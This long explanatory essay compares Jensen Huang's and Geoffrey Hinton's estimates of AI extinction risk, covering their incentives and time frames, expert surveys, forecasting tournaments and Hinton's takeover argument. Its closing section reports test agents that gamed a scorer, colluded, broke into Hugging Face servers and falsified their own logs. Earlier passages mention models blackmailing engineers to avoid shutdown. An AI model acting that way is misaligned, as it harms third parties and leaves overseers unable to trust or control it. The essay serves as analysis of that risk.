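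Less is known about Hinton's finances, because a retired professor doesn't have to report to shareholders. He earned money from Google, first by selling it his company and then as an employee. In 2021 the Canadian AI company Cohere named him among its individual investors. If he still holds that stake, or any Google shares, he would tend to gain from rapid progress in AI and lose from the slowdown he is asking for. Ingham reports that Cohere objected in September to Anthropic's proposal that AI companies set joint safety standards. Hinton could still be motivated by wanting to be proved right, but nobody can measure that motive, and Huang's reputation also depends on being right.

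All three men therefore have something to gain or lose, so it helps to separate testimony from argument. When Huang says that he knows exactly what AI is, or that ten times as many people work on safety, a listener has to take his word for it or find another source. His interest matters there, because people with a stake tend to notice and mention the facts that suit them, even when they are sincere. But anyone can examine the comparison with aeroplanes without trusting Huang, and its weakness over independent failures would be the same whoever made it.

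The same distinction applies to Huang's opponents. Amodei's account of what happens inside Anthropic is testimony, and outsiders have good reason to want it checked. Hinton's 10–20% estimate is also mostly testimony, since it is his own judgement and he has published no calculation that others could repeat. His independence from the AI companies gives the estimate some credibility but doesn't make it accurate.

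Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suggest in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should* that AI bosses may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also be capable of killing everyone, since the two are "not mutually exclusive". By the same reasoning, Huang may be defending his sales when he says the world won't end by 2030, and he may also be right.

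## Do 0% and 10–20% answer the same question?

Huang's claim about 2030 and Hinton's estimate could both be right, because they concern different events over different periods. A risk estimate is incomplete without an event, a date, and an assumption about what people will do in the meantime. Neither man has given all three, so anyone comparing their figures has to supply what is missing.

### What each man means by disaster

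Huang told CBS that "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" (Hussein, 2026, *There’s a ‘0% chance’ AI will end the world by 2030*, New York Post). Huang did not define the end of the world. CBS News presented him as rejecting predictions that AI could "destroy humanity", and Hussein also took him to mean extinction, which is the natural reading.

Hinton has given 10–20% as the chance both of AI taking control and of AI wiping out humanity, but the two should not have the same probability. If the chance of a takeover is 10–20% and a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction from a takeover is 5–10%. According to Fortune, Hinton called his number a "wild guess" in spring 2025, so he probably never meant it to be precise enough to distinguish the two.

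"Catastrophe", the word in reports of the NDTV interview, is broader still. If AI agents shut down hospitals and power stations and a million people died, most people would call it a catastrophe, but it would be neither a takeover nor the end of the world, so Huang's 0% does not rule it out. If Hinton's 10–20% includes such disasters, his figure for extinction alone must be lower, and the two men disagree less than they seem to.

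### Where the dates come from

Huang probably took the year 2030 from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Axios reported, and CBS released Huang's answer ten days later. If so, Hinton was objecting to a figure that Huang had given in reply to Coxon.

It may also explain why Huang chose zero. Strictly, to deny that something *could* happen is to say it has no chance of happening. But in ordinary speech, "could" usually means the chance is big enough to worry about, and Huang may only have been denying that.

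Journalists can easily lose the date when they retell the story. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, kept it, but the summary of Hong's article gives Huang's view as "a 0% chance" of AI doomsday. Someone reading only that summary would think Huang had ruled out disaster forever.

Hinton's timescale has shortened. Ifeng's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, reports that he broadly agreed with one researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Ifeng attributes the estimate to Coxon, but it matches the one Evan Hubinger gave in his reply to Coxon. Hinton thought 10% was not unreasonable, although nobody really knew how to calculate it. He also said he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or even fewer.

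The 30 years in his 2024 estimate may therefore be out of date. His own remarks give some support to a period of about ten years, at least for the 10% figure. But the ten years might instead be his guess at how long AI will take to become dangerous, in which case much of the risk would come later. In October, Constantin still described the 10–20% as covering "the coming decades".

### Converting the figures to the same period

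Hinton's figure needs converting to the roughly four years up to 2030. Suppose the risk is 10% over 30 years and is the same every year. The chance of avoiding disaster for all 30 years is 0.9, so the chance of avoiding it for four years is 0.9^(4/30), or about 0.986, which leaves a risk of about 1.4%. If the 30-year risk is 20%, the four-year risk is 1 − 0.8^(4/30), or about 2.9%.

A constant risk isn't very plausible, since Hinton is worried about AI that is much more capable than today's. If the yearly risk instead starts at zero and rises in a straight line, the accumulated risk grows with the square of the time. The first four years then contain only about (4/30)², or 1.8%, of the 30-year total, compared with 13% if the risk is constant. That puts the risk by 2030 between 0.2% and 0.4%.

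The same calculations for a ten-year period give higher results:

| Assumption | Risk in the first four years, if the total is 10% | Risk in the first four years, if the total is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years, constant yearly risk | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 30 years, yearly risk rising from zero | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 10 years, constant yearly risk | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| 10 years, yearly risk rising from zero | 1.7% | 3.5% |

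Both patterns are only illustrations. Hinton has not said how he thinks the risk is spread over time, and the real pattern could be quite different from either.

Even so, the table shows that the figures are closer than they sound. If Hinton's range covers 30 years and most of the danger comes late, he and Huang could give the same answer about 2030, because 0.2% and 0.4% both round to 0%. If it covers ten years, they could not, because even the lowest result is 1.7%. The length of Hinton's period matters more here than whether he says 10% or 20%.

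Both could also be right for another reason. Fortune once reported Hinton's 10–20% as the chance of AI wiping out humans *after* the development of superintelligence. On that reading, the overall risk by 2030 is 10–20% multiplied by the chance that superintelligence exists by then. If that chance were 10%, the overall risk would be 1–2%, or less if the disaster took several years to follow. Someone confident that superintelligence would not arrive before 2030 could therefore accept Hinton's figure and still say that the risk by 2030 was nearly zero.

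Reaching 2030 safely would not decide between them, either. Suppose the risk is 10% over 30 years, at a constant yearly rate, and the world gets through the first four years safely. The risk over the remaining 26 years would still be 8.7%, so Hinton would have little reason to change his mind even though Huang had been right about 2030.

Huang's 0% for 2030 may be compatible with Hinton's estimate, but his wider view is not. According to Constantin, Huang also rejected the 10–20% figure for the coming decades, saying that it was "not grounded on science". In July he told Axios that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense", without setting a date.

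### What people do in the meantime

The risk also depends on how companies and governments behave. In CINA Radio's summary of the NDTV interview, Hinton warns of serious consequences if nobody checks AI development in time. It is less clear whether his percentage depends on the same condition. On *Newsnight* he said countries would eventually cooperate to stop AI from replacing people, because they all have an interest in doing so, but he was unsure whether they would act soon enough.

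If he has already allowed for that cooperation in his figure, the danger without it must be greater. Suppose there is an even chance that governments act in time, and that acting removes the danger completely. An overall risk of 10% would then mean a 20% risk if they fail to act. If his 10% instead assumes no new safeguards, the overall risk is 5%. A listener who doesn't know which he means could be wrong by a factor of two about the danger of doing nothing.

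Huang also makes an assumption about behaviour. He wants companies to hold back any system that isn't ready or safe, the Indian news agency IANS reported. If every company did this, and could always tell which systems were safe, the risk would be lower. His 0% may describe a world in which everyone takes his advice. A government has to plan for the possibility that some companies will ignore it, or will try to follow it and make a mistake.

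### Why zero is different from very unlikely

Dina observes that Huang's earlier complaint, that apocalyptic predictions have no grounding in science, was about evidence rather than probability. The change to probability matters because a lack of evidence counts against any exact number, so if science cannot support 10%, it is hard to see how it supports 0%.

Zero also differs from every other small probability in that, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise it. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, so odds of zero stay at zero.

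Suppose someone puts the chance that AI is a real danger to humanity at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and an AI agent then copies itself onto outside computers and blocks its engineers' attempts to delete it. If such an event is 20 times more likely when the danger is real, the odds become 20 to 999, and the probability rises to about 2%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to 29%, and a third to 89%.

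Somebody who starts at exactly zero is still at zero after all three events. The exact starting point matters for small numbers too. Someone who started at one in a million would have reached only 0.8%, so people who all say "very unlikely" would not all react to the same news in the same way.

Huang almost certainly wasn't claiming this kind of certainty. An earlier conversation suggests he uses such phrases loosely, as many people do. According to Wccftech, when Joe Rogan asked him about people losing control to AI, Huang answered, "I just think it's not going to happen", and immediately added that it was "extremely unlikely". Strictly speaking, those are different claims, but Huang used one to explain the other. If he did the same on CBS, the argument from Bayes' rule applies to his wording but not to his opinion.

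### When a small risk is worth acting on

If the outcome is extinction, even the lowest results in the table, 0.2% and 0.4%, correspond to 16 million and 32 million expected deaths. Governments spend a great deal to prevent much smaller losses.

Extinction also differs from other large losses because nobody could recover from it. After a flood or a financial crisis, people can find out what went wrong and prepare better for the next one. Hinton told *The Guardian* that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance", as Constantin reports. A government that slows AI down and later finds that there was no danger will have lost some time and money, but it can let companies speed up again. It could not correct the mistake of underestimating the danger. This gives it a reason to be more cautious than the average number of deaths alone would suggest.

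The problem with this reasoning is that it can justify almost any precaution. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability makes the average loss enormous, and it is easy to imagine a tiny chance of disaster from nearly any new technology. Philosophers call an extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to cause an unimaginably large harm unless you hand over your wallet. You don't believe the threat, but you can't be completely certain it's false, and multiplying the harm by the small probability that it's real seems to show that you should pay. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, though philosophers disagree about what.

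Precautions can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die waiting for medical advances that a slowdown delays. Suppose a slowdown lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which saves eight million lives on average. By this measure, it is still worth doing if the delayed advances would have saved five million people, but not if they would have saved ten million. A slowdown could also let a less careful country take the lead in AI, which might be hard to reverse. Someone who considers the remote dangers of only one option, whether going ahead or stopping, will always find a case for the other.

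Part of the answer depends on what supports the small probability. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could reply that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without any such effect. That was a good reason to put the risk extremely close to zero and to go ahead, even though the feared loss was total. Nobody has a comparable record for AI that is more intelligent than people, so Huang can't dismiss the risk in the same way. But the lack of a record doesn't show that the risk is high.

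The objection is strongest against someone who accepts that the chance of disaster is one in a billion and still demands a slowdown because the loss would be so great. Hinton instead compares AI to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and refusing to board that bus doesn't require an unusual theory about tiny probabilities. His argument depends on having some reason to think the chance is anywhere near 10%.

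## Where does Hinton's 10–20% come from, and do other experts agree?

Hinton's 10–20% is a judgement with no published calculation behind it, and he says nobody could calculate the risk properly. Many AI researchers give similar numbers in surveys. People with a good record of forecasting other kinds of events tend to give much lower ones.

### How he arrives at the number

In reply to Huang's 0%, Hinton said that nobody can assess the risk scientifically because nothing like it has happened before, so everyone relies on gut feeling. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese article from October 2026, reports this and Hinton's observation that people's gut feelings often agree with their financial interests. Ifeng reports that he gave much the same reason on *Newsnight* in September.

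Hinton's own gut feeling is higher than his public figure. In June 2024, answering questions at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he said that he personally put the existential threat above 50%. He didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and he considered 10–20% plausible once he had taken everyone's opinions into account.

He has not explained how much weight he gives to those opinions. For example, someone whose own estimate is 50%, and whose colleagues' estimate is 5%, would reach about 16% by giving their own view a quarter of the weight (0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 5), or 27.5% by giving it half.

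Moving towards other people's estimates is sensible if they are about as well informed as you are. But Hinton has adjusted his figure towards what his colleagues think, and some of them have probably adjusted theirs towards his, so the similar figures from surveys of researchers don't independently confirm his 10–20%. His private estimate is better evidence of what he concludes by himself, although it is now more than two years old.

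Hinton told *The Guardian* that he only wanted the number to make people understand that something very serious could really happen, and that he wasn't making a prediction. According to DoNews, he added that "we don't know" how serious the risk is. This helps explain why he has given the same range for such different outcomes.

### His estimates since 2023

According to DoNews, Hinton first gave a figure in 2023, the year he left Google, when he put the chance of AI having catastrophic consequences for humanity at about 10%. The range of 10–20% became famous in December 2024, after an interview on BBC radio's *Today* programme. When the presenter asked whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse, Hinton said not really, and gave the chance as 10–20%. Sajid Javid, a former British finance minister who was also in the studio, pointed out that this was an increase,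 and Hinton replied that if his estimate had changed at all, it had gone up. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024), a Greek report from the same week, gives the period for the estimate as the next 30 years.

In April 2025, CBS News' *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reported 10–20% as the risk that AI will "eventually" take control, rather than cause extinction, and gave no date. Hinton's figure was for extinction again in June, when, according to Rogelberg's August article *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025), he put the chance of AI displacing and wiping out humans at 10–20%. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista instead reports a 20% chance of extinction through loss of control, from his appearance on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, also released in June 2025. Both reports may therefore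 come from the same conversation, with El Cronista giving only the top of the range.

| Date | Where he said it | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Around the time he left Google | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | None given |
| June 2024 | METR | Over 50% privately, 10–20% after allowing for others' views | Existential threat | None given |
| December 2024 | BBC, *Today* | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
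| April 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI takes control | "Eventually" |
| June 2025 | *The Diary of a CEO* | 20%, or 10–20% in other reports from that month | Human extinction | None given |
| 9 September 2026 | BBC, *Newsnight* | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills everyone | Ten years |
| 22 September 2026 (reported) | NDTV | 10–20% | Catastrophe | None given |
| 13 October 2026 | *The Guardian* | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades |
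| 21 October 2026 | *El País* | 1% | AI will "destroy us" | None in the headline |

Apart from the last row and his private view, the estimates have hardly changed in three years. Over that time AI changed a great deal, and Hinton went from thinking the danger might be decades away to thinking it might arrive in about ten years. An estimate that responded to evidence would probably have changed too, unless good and bad news cancelled out. Perhaps 10–20% has become a phrase he repeats, in which case it reflects little of what he has learned since 2024. But his view could also have changed while the figure stayed the same, if the figure now covers a shorter period.

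### The 1% headline

The *El País* figure of 1% looks like a reversal. Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, interviewed Hinton in Tenerife, where he was attending the Starmus science festival. The headline quotes him: "I'm not a doomer. I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". A doomer here is someone who thinks AI is very likely to destroy humanity. Ifeng reports that six weeks earlier, on *Newsnight*, Hinton had said it would be silly to put the chance at just 1%. The *Guardian* interview, in which he defended giving a figure of 10%, had appeared eight days before.

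He may have changed his mind. If so, he did it very quickly, and nothing he said afterwards suggests that he had become less worried. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reported on 3 November that Hinton thought people might turn out to have been better off without AI. Hinton also warned of a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary failure of power or financial systems. Later that month he told Channel 4 News that AI could threaten mankind, as Kennedy reports. These warnings don't prove that he still believed in 10–20%, since a person can expect a blackout and still think extinction very unlikely. But he would probably have mentioned it if he had cut his estimate by nine-tenths.

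Hinton may have used the two figures for different outcomes. If the chance of an AI takeover is 10–20% and the chance of extinction is 1%, then people survive at least nine takeovers out of ten. That fits what he told CBS in 2025, when he was talking about control, but not his *Guardian* interview, where the 10–20% was for AI wiping out humanity. The figures could also cover different periods, since a 1% chance over the next few years is compatible with 10% over several decades.

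The newspaper may also have shortened or misunderstood what he said. Dropping the words "at least" would turn a warning into a reassurance. The Spanish version, El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA* (2026), also has 1% in its headline, so the number didn't come from the translation into English. An error could have entered earlier, if Hinton spoke in English and the newspaper first translated his words into Spanish. The introduction to the interview describes his transformation into "a prophet of catastrophe", which seems inconsistent with the headline, in which he says he isn't a doomer.

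The headline doesn't show which explanation is right. A single 1% figure with no stated time period is weak evidence against a range he had repeated for more than two years, so 10–20% is still the better guide to what he thinks. Anyone who quotes that range as his settled view should also mention the 1%.

### What other leading scientists say

Scientists with credentials similar to Hinton's disagree widely about the risk. *Is there a 10% chance that AI will kill us all?* (Llaneras, 2026) compares four who shared a Spanish prize in 2022 for their work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers): Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Bengio put the risk at 20% in 2023, and asked people to convince him that he was wrong "because I would be much happier". Hassabis would only call it "definitely not zero and probably not negligible". LeCun considers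 it smaller than the risk from an asteroid, which is far below 1% in any one century.

Their disagreement is hard to blame on ignorance, since all four understand how neural networks work. It suggests that knowing how to build AI does not tell you how dangerous it will become. A listener also can't use Hinton's Nobel Prize to decide the question, because LeCun has nearly as good credentials and disagrees with him.

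### Surveys of AI researchers

Hinton's public range of 10–20% is close to the middle of his profession, judging by the newest survey from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Llaneras reports that half of the 1,580 researchers gave a probability of 10% or more that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control away from people. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, using answers from 2024.

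The researchers gave these answers before AI agents could work for hours at a time and well before the attack on Hugging Face. That news might have raised their estimates, but two more years of using AI safely at work may also have reassured some of them.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier round of the survey, answered by 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Different groups got slightly different questions. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%, though nobody's answer is close to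 14%.

Reporters can therefore choose between an alarming number and a less alarming one from the same data. The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is a more natural choice for someone who wants a single probability to act on and thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because it gives the worried minority some weight.

Because the survey question covers "disempowerment" as well as extinction, its result supports Hinton's CBS statement about AI taking control more directly than it supports his statements about extinction.

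### Forecasters who are not AI specialists

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes the most careful comparison of AI experts with other forecasters, which took place in the summer and autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, recruited 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests about politics and economics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, read other teams' arguments and revised their numbers. The organisers paid prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasoning.

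The median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity over a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The two groups' forecasts did not converge after months of debate.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has a figure close to the superforecasters'. Its users give AI a 0.6% chance of causing extinction or near-extinction before 2100, according to Llaneras. They also name AI as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe, at 30%, followed by nuclear war at 29%, biotechnology at 23% and climate change at 10%. These add up to 92%, so they presumably show how likely each cause is if a catastrophe happens, not how likely a catastrophe is.

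| Group | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None given | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent loss of control | None reported | At least about 10% |
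| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or close to it | By 2100 | 0.6% |

The 0.38% and 10% estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and periods. But they also depend on who was asked, since the AI experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for the same period.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to discuss the risk over eight weeks. At the end, the worried group still gave a median of about 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics about 0.1%. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at about 30% and the worried group at about 40%. They disagreed about speed as much as about danger, since the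 sceptics mostly expected change to come slowly enough for people to deal with problems as they arose.

In October 2026 a 35-member commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked threats to human health up to 2100 by how severe they would be. Its members put malicious use of AI and nuclear conflict at the top but said the likelihood was still low, DoNews reports. This gives some support to Hinton's view that AI is among the gravest dangers, but the ranking concerns people misusing AI, whereas he worries most about AI that nobody controls. The commission also gave no percentage, and "low" could describe 10% or 0.01%, so its judgement doesn't confirm his number.

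### How reliable are these estimates?

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. In the 2023 round, about 15% of the researchers invited replied, and 38–51% of those gave a figure of at least 10%, depending on the question. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, only 6–8% of all those invited would have answered 10% or more. That assumption is extreme, but the survey data alone can't rule it out. The tournament had a similar problem, because many of its experts had links to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

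Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objects to relying on AI specialists at all. Ball argues that they are not gurus, that most of their predictions have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. This objection has some merit, because people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to choose a career in it and then spend their days with others who agree.

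The tournament also asked whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated the speed of progress, and the superforecasters had done worse. That is a reason not to assume that their lower figure for extinction is more accurate. But it doesn't show that the experts' higher figure is right, because AI can improve faster than people expect without trying to kill anyone.

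Small changes in wording also have large effects. In the 2023 survey, another group of researchers estimated the chance that human *inability to control* AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances causing the same outcome in any way. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, because every disaster caused by a failure to control AI is also a disaster caused by AI. The words "inability to control" probably helped respondents picture how a disaster would happen, which tends to make an event seem more likely.

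The form of the answer matters even more. The researchers who ran the tournament also asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was about 5% among people who answered with a percentage, but about one in 15 million among others who answered in the form "one in so many" and were given examples of rare events for comparison. The format may affect specialists who have thought about the subject for years less. Still, many people feel that 1% is the smallest number available, so a survey that asks for percentages is likely to overstate tiny risks.

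Nobody can check these estimates against results, either. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters are well calibrated because they see every day whether it rained and can correct themselves. Human extinction has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two. Their skill at those questions and Hinton's skill at designing neural networks may not carry over to predicting a unique event decades away.

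Agreement between researchers can't make up for the lack of results. If a thousand people each measure a table, the average is accurate because their errors are mostly independent and cancel out. But a thousand researchers who have read the same essays and heard Hinton say 10–20% could all be wrong in the same direction. Surveying more of them would then only measure their shared opinion more precisely.

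### Why give a number at all?

Hinton's figure has many weaknesses, and Huang's complaint that it is unscientific has some force. The usual argument for giving a figure anyway is that people who refuse to state a probability still have to act on one. Suppose a slowdown would halve the chance of extinction but delay medical treatments that would have saved four million lives. If the risk of extinction is 0.1%, halving it would also save four million of the world's eight billion people on average. The slowdown therefore saves lives on average if the risk is above 0.1% and loses lives if it is below. An official who accepts those assumptions and opposes the slowdown is acting as though the risk is below 0.1%, and stating that figure would let other people challenge it.

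Describing the risk in words can cause confusion too. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. If Hinton only called the risk from AI serious, listeners couldn't tell whether he meant 50%, 10% or 1%. The *El País* headline caused confusion because people could compare its number with his earlier ones.

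This reply justifies giving an estimate, but not presenting it as more precise or authoritative than it is. Someone could reasonably give a wide range, such as 0.1% to 20%, and explain what would move them towards either end. That would reflect what experts currently know more fairly than any single number.

Llaneras thinks the exact figure matters less than it seems, because every very powerful technology carries risks and it is enough to accept that AI is powerful. That is true when deciding whether governments should study the danger and prepare for it, since even the superforecasters' 0.38% would justify a lot of work. The figure matters more when deciding on a slowdown, which has real drawbacks. A government might accept a long delay to avoid a 10% chance of extinction but only a short one to avoid a 0.4% chance, so it needs some reason to prefer one figure to the other.

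## Why does Hinton think AI could take control, and what evidence bears on it?

Hinton thinks AI could take control from people without hating them, just because they stood in the way of its goal. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that the risk people understood least when he left Google was that AI smarter than they are "may not need us at all and may just take over". Kennedy reports that Hinton said something similar in November 2026, that a superintelligent AI could easily get rid of people if it "saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted".

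He has made the argument in pieces over several years. Put together, it has four steps:

1. AI becomes more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. Copies of an AI model can share what each of them learns, so together they learn much faster than people.
3. An AI agent with a goal forms subgoals, and two subgoals that help with almost any goal are staying in operation and gaining more control.
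4. An agent that is more capable than the people overseeing it can persuade or outwit them when they try to stop it.

Someone who accepts all four should expect people to lose control of AI, unless its goals include looking after them.

### Which steps are observed and which are conjecture?

AI models already do some work better than most people, including a lot of programming, but none is better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first step is therefore a forecast, though it extends a measurable trend.

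Sharing knowledge between copies of a neural network is an established technique. Everything a network has learned is in its weights. During training, a company can run a thousand copies of a model on a thousand different sets of examples, work out how each copy's weights should change, and apply the average change to all of them, so that every copy benefits from all thousand sets. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and each sentence carries very little information. But companies normally fix a model's weights before they release it, so a copy that works out something useful for one customer doesn't automatically pass it on to the other copies.

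Any agent that can plan will break its task into subgoals. To book a holiday, for example, it must first find out when its user is free. Hinton told Zhao that agents are "obviously a lot more worrisome" than AI that only makes suggestions, because they act in the world. The more controversial claim is that agents will try to stay in operation and gain control. An agent can't finish its task after someone switches it off, and it has more ways to succeed if it controls more computers or money. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different goals would converge on the same means.

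This logic shows only that survival and control would be useful to an agent. A trained model might not act on that, for instance if it has learned to treat being switched off as the normal end of a job. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, reports Hinton's stronger claim that a superintelligent AI *will* have a strong desire to survive. The models that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down give that claim some support, but researchers had invented the situations in which this happened.

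The last step is mostly conjecture, since nobody has ever tried to stop a superintelligence. Greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. A brilliant prisoner may be unable to open a locked door, though he may have a better chance of getting out if he can talk to the guards.

Small differences of opinion about each step can greatly change the conclusion. Engineers already do the sharing of knowledge, so that step can be set aside. If each of the other three has a 50% chance of being right, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all three are right is 12.5%, which happens to be within Hinton's 10–20%. If each has an 80% chance, the total is 51%, and if each has a 20% chance, it is 0.8%. Hinton has not published a calculation like this, but it helps explain how well-informed people can disagree so widely.

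### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of progress towards the first step is METR's *time horizon*. Researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, give the same tasks to an AI model, and plot how often the model succeeds against how long the people took. The model usually succeeds less often on longer tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

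Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling continued for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The trend could slow before then.

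A horizon of 27 hours means that the model fails half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours. The figure doesn't measure how long the model works, since it may finish much sooner than a person would. An AI that needed to evade its overseers for months would have to be far more reliable.

The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were 28–47% longer if the analysis counted people's failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also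 change the doubling time.

A bigger limitation is that computers can't check the answers to many important tasks. Companies improve models by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding success, which works well for mathematics and programming but is harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hinton's first step requires AI to exceed people at this kind of work too, and fast progress in programming doesn't show when that will happen.

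The weakness in judgement also affects how soon AI could improve itself without people, which Hinton told Kennedy is close. Earlier in November METR had assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He may be right, but doubling the speed of researchers who still choose what to work on is different from replacing them. If models remain poor at choosing research directions, people will be needed for longer than the extrapolation implies.

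### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, to test how well they could break into practice software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and that agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually did so, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

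The agents broke into another company's servers to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found, within hours, a cheat that produced the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them too. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the cheat would have worked without the break-in.

The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly took part. An OpenAI researcher suggested this could be because the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators had no mandate to look into it.

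Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, all small and easy to spot. In every case the investigators saw, the agents said they altered records to trick the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, adds that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst examples, an agent gave a harmful code change an innocent description.

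The investigation had important limits. It lasted six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential material from the report. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. That model was itself responsible for about 5% of the attack. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their account may therefore be too favorable to the agents.

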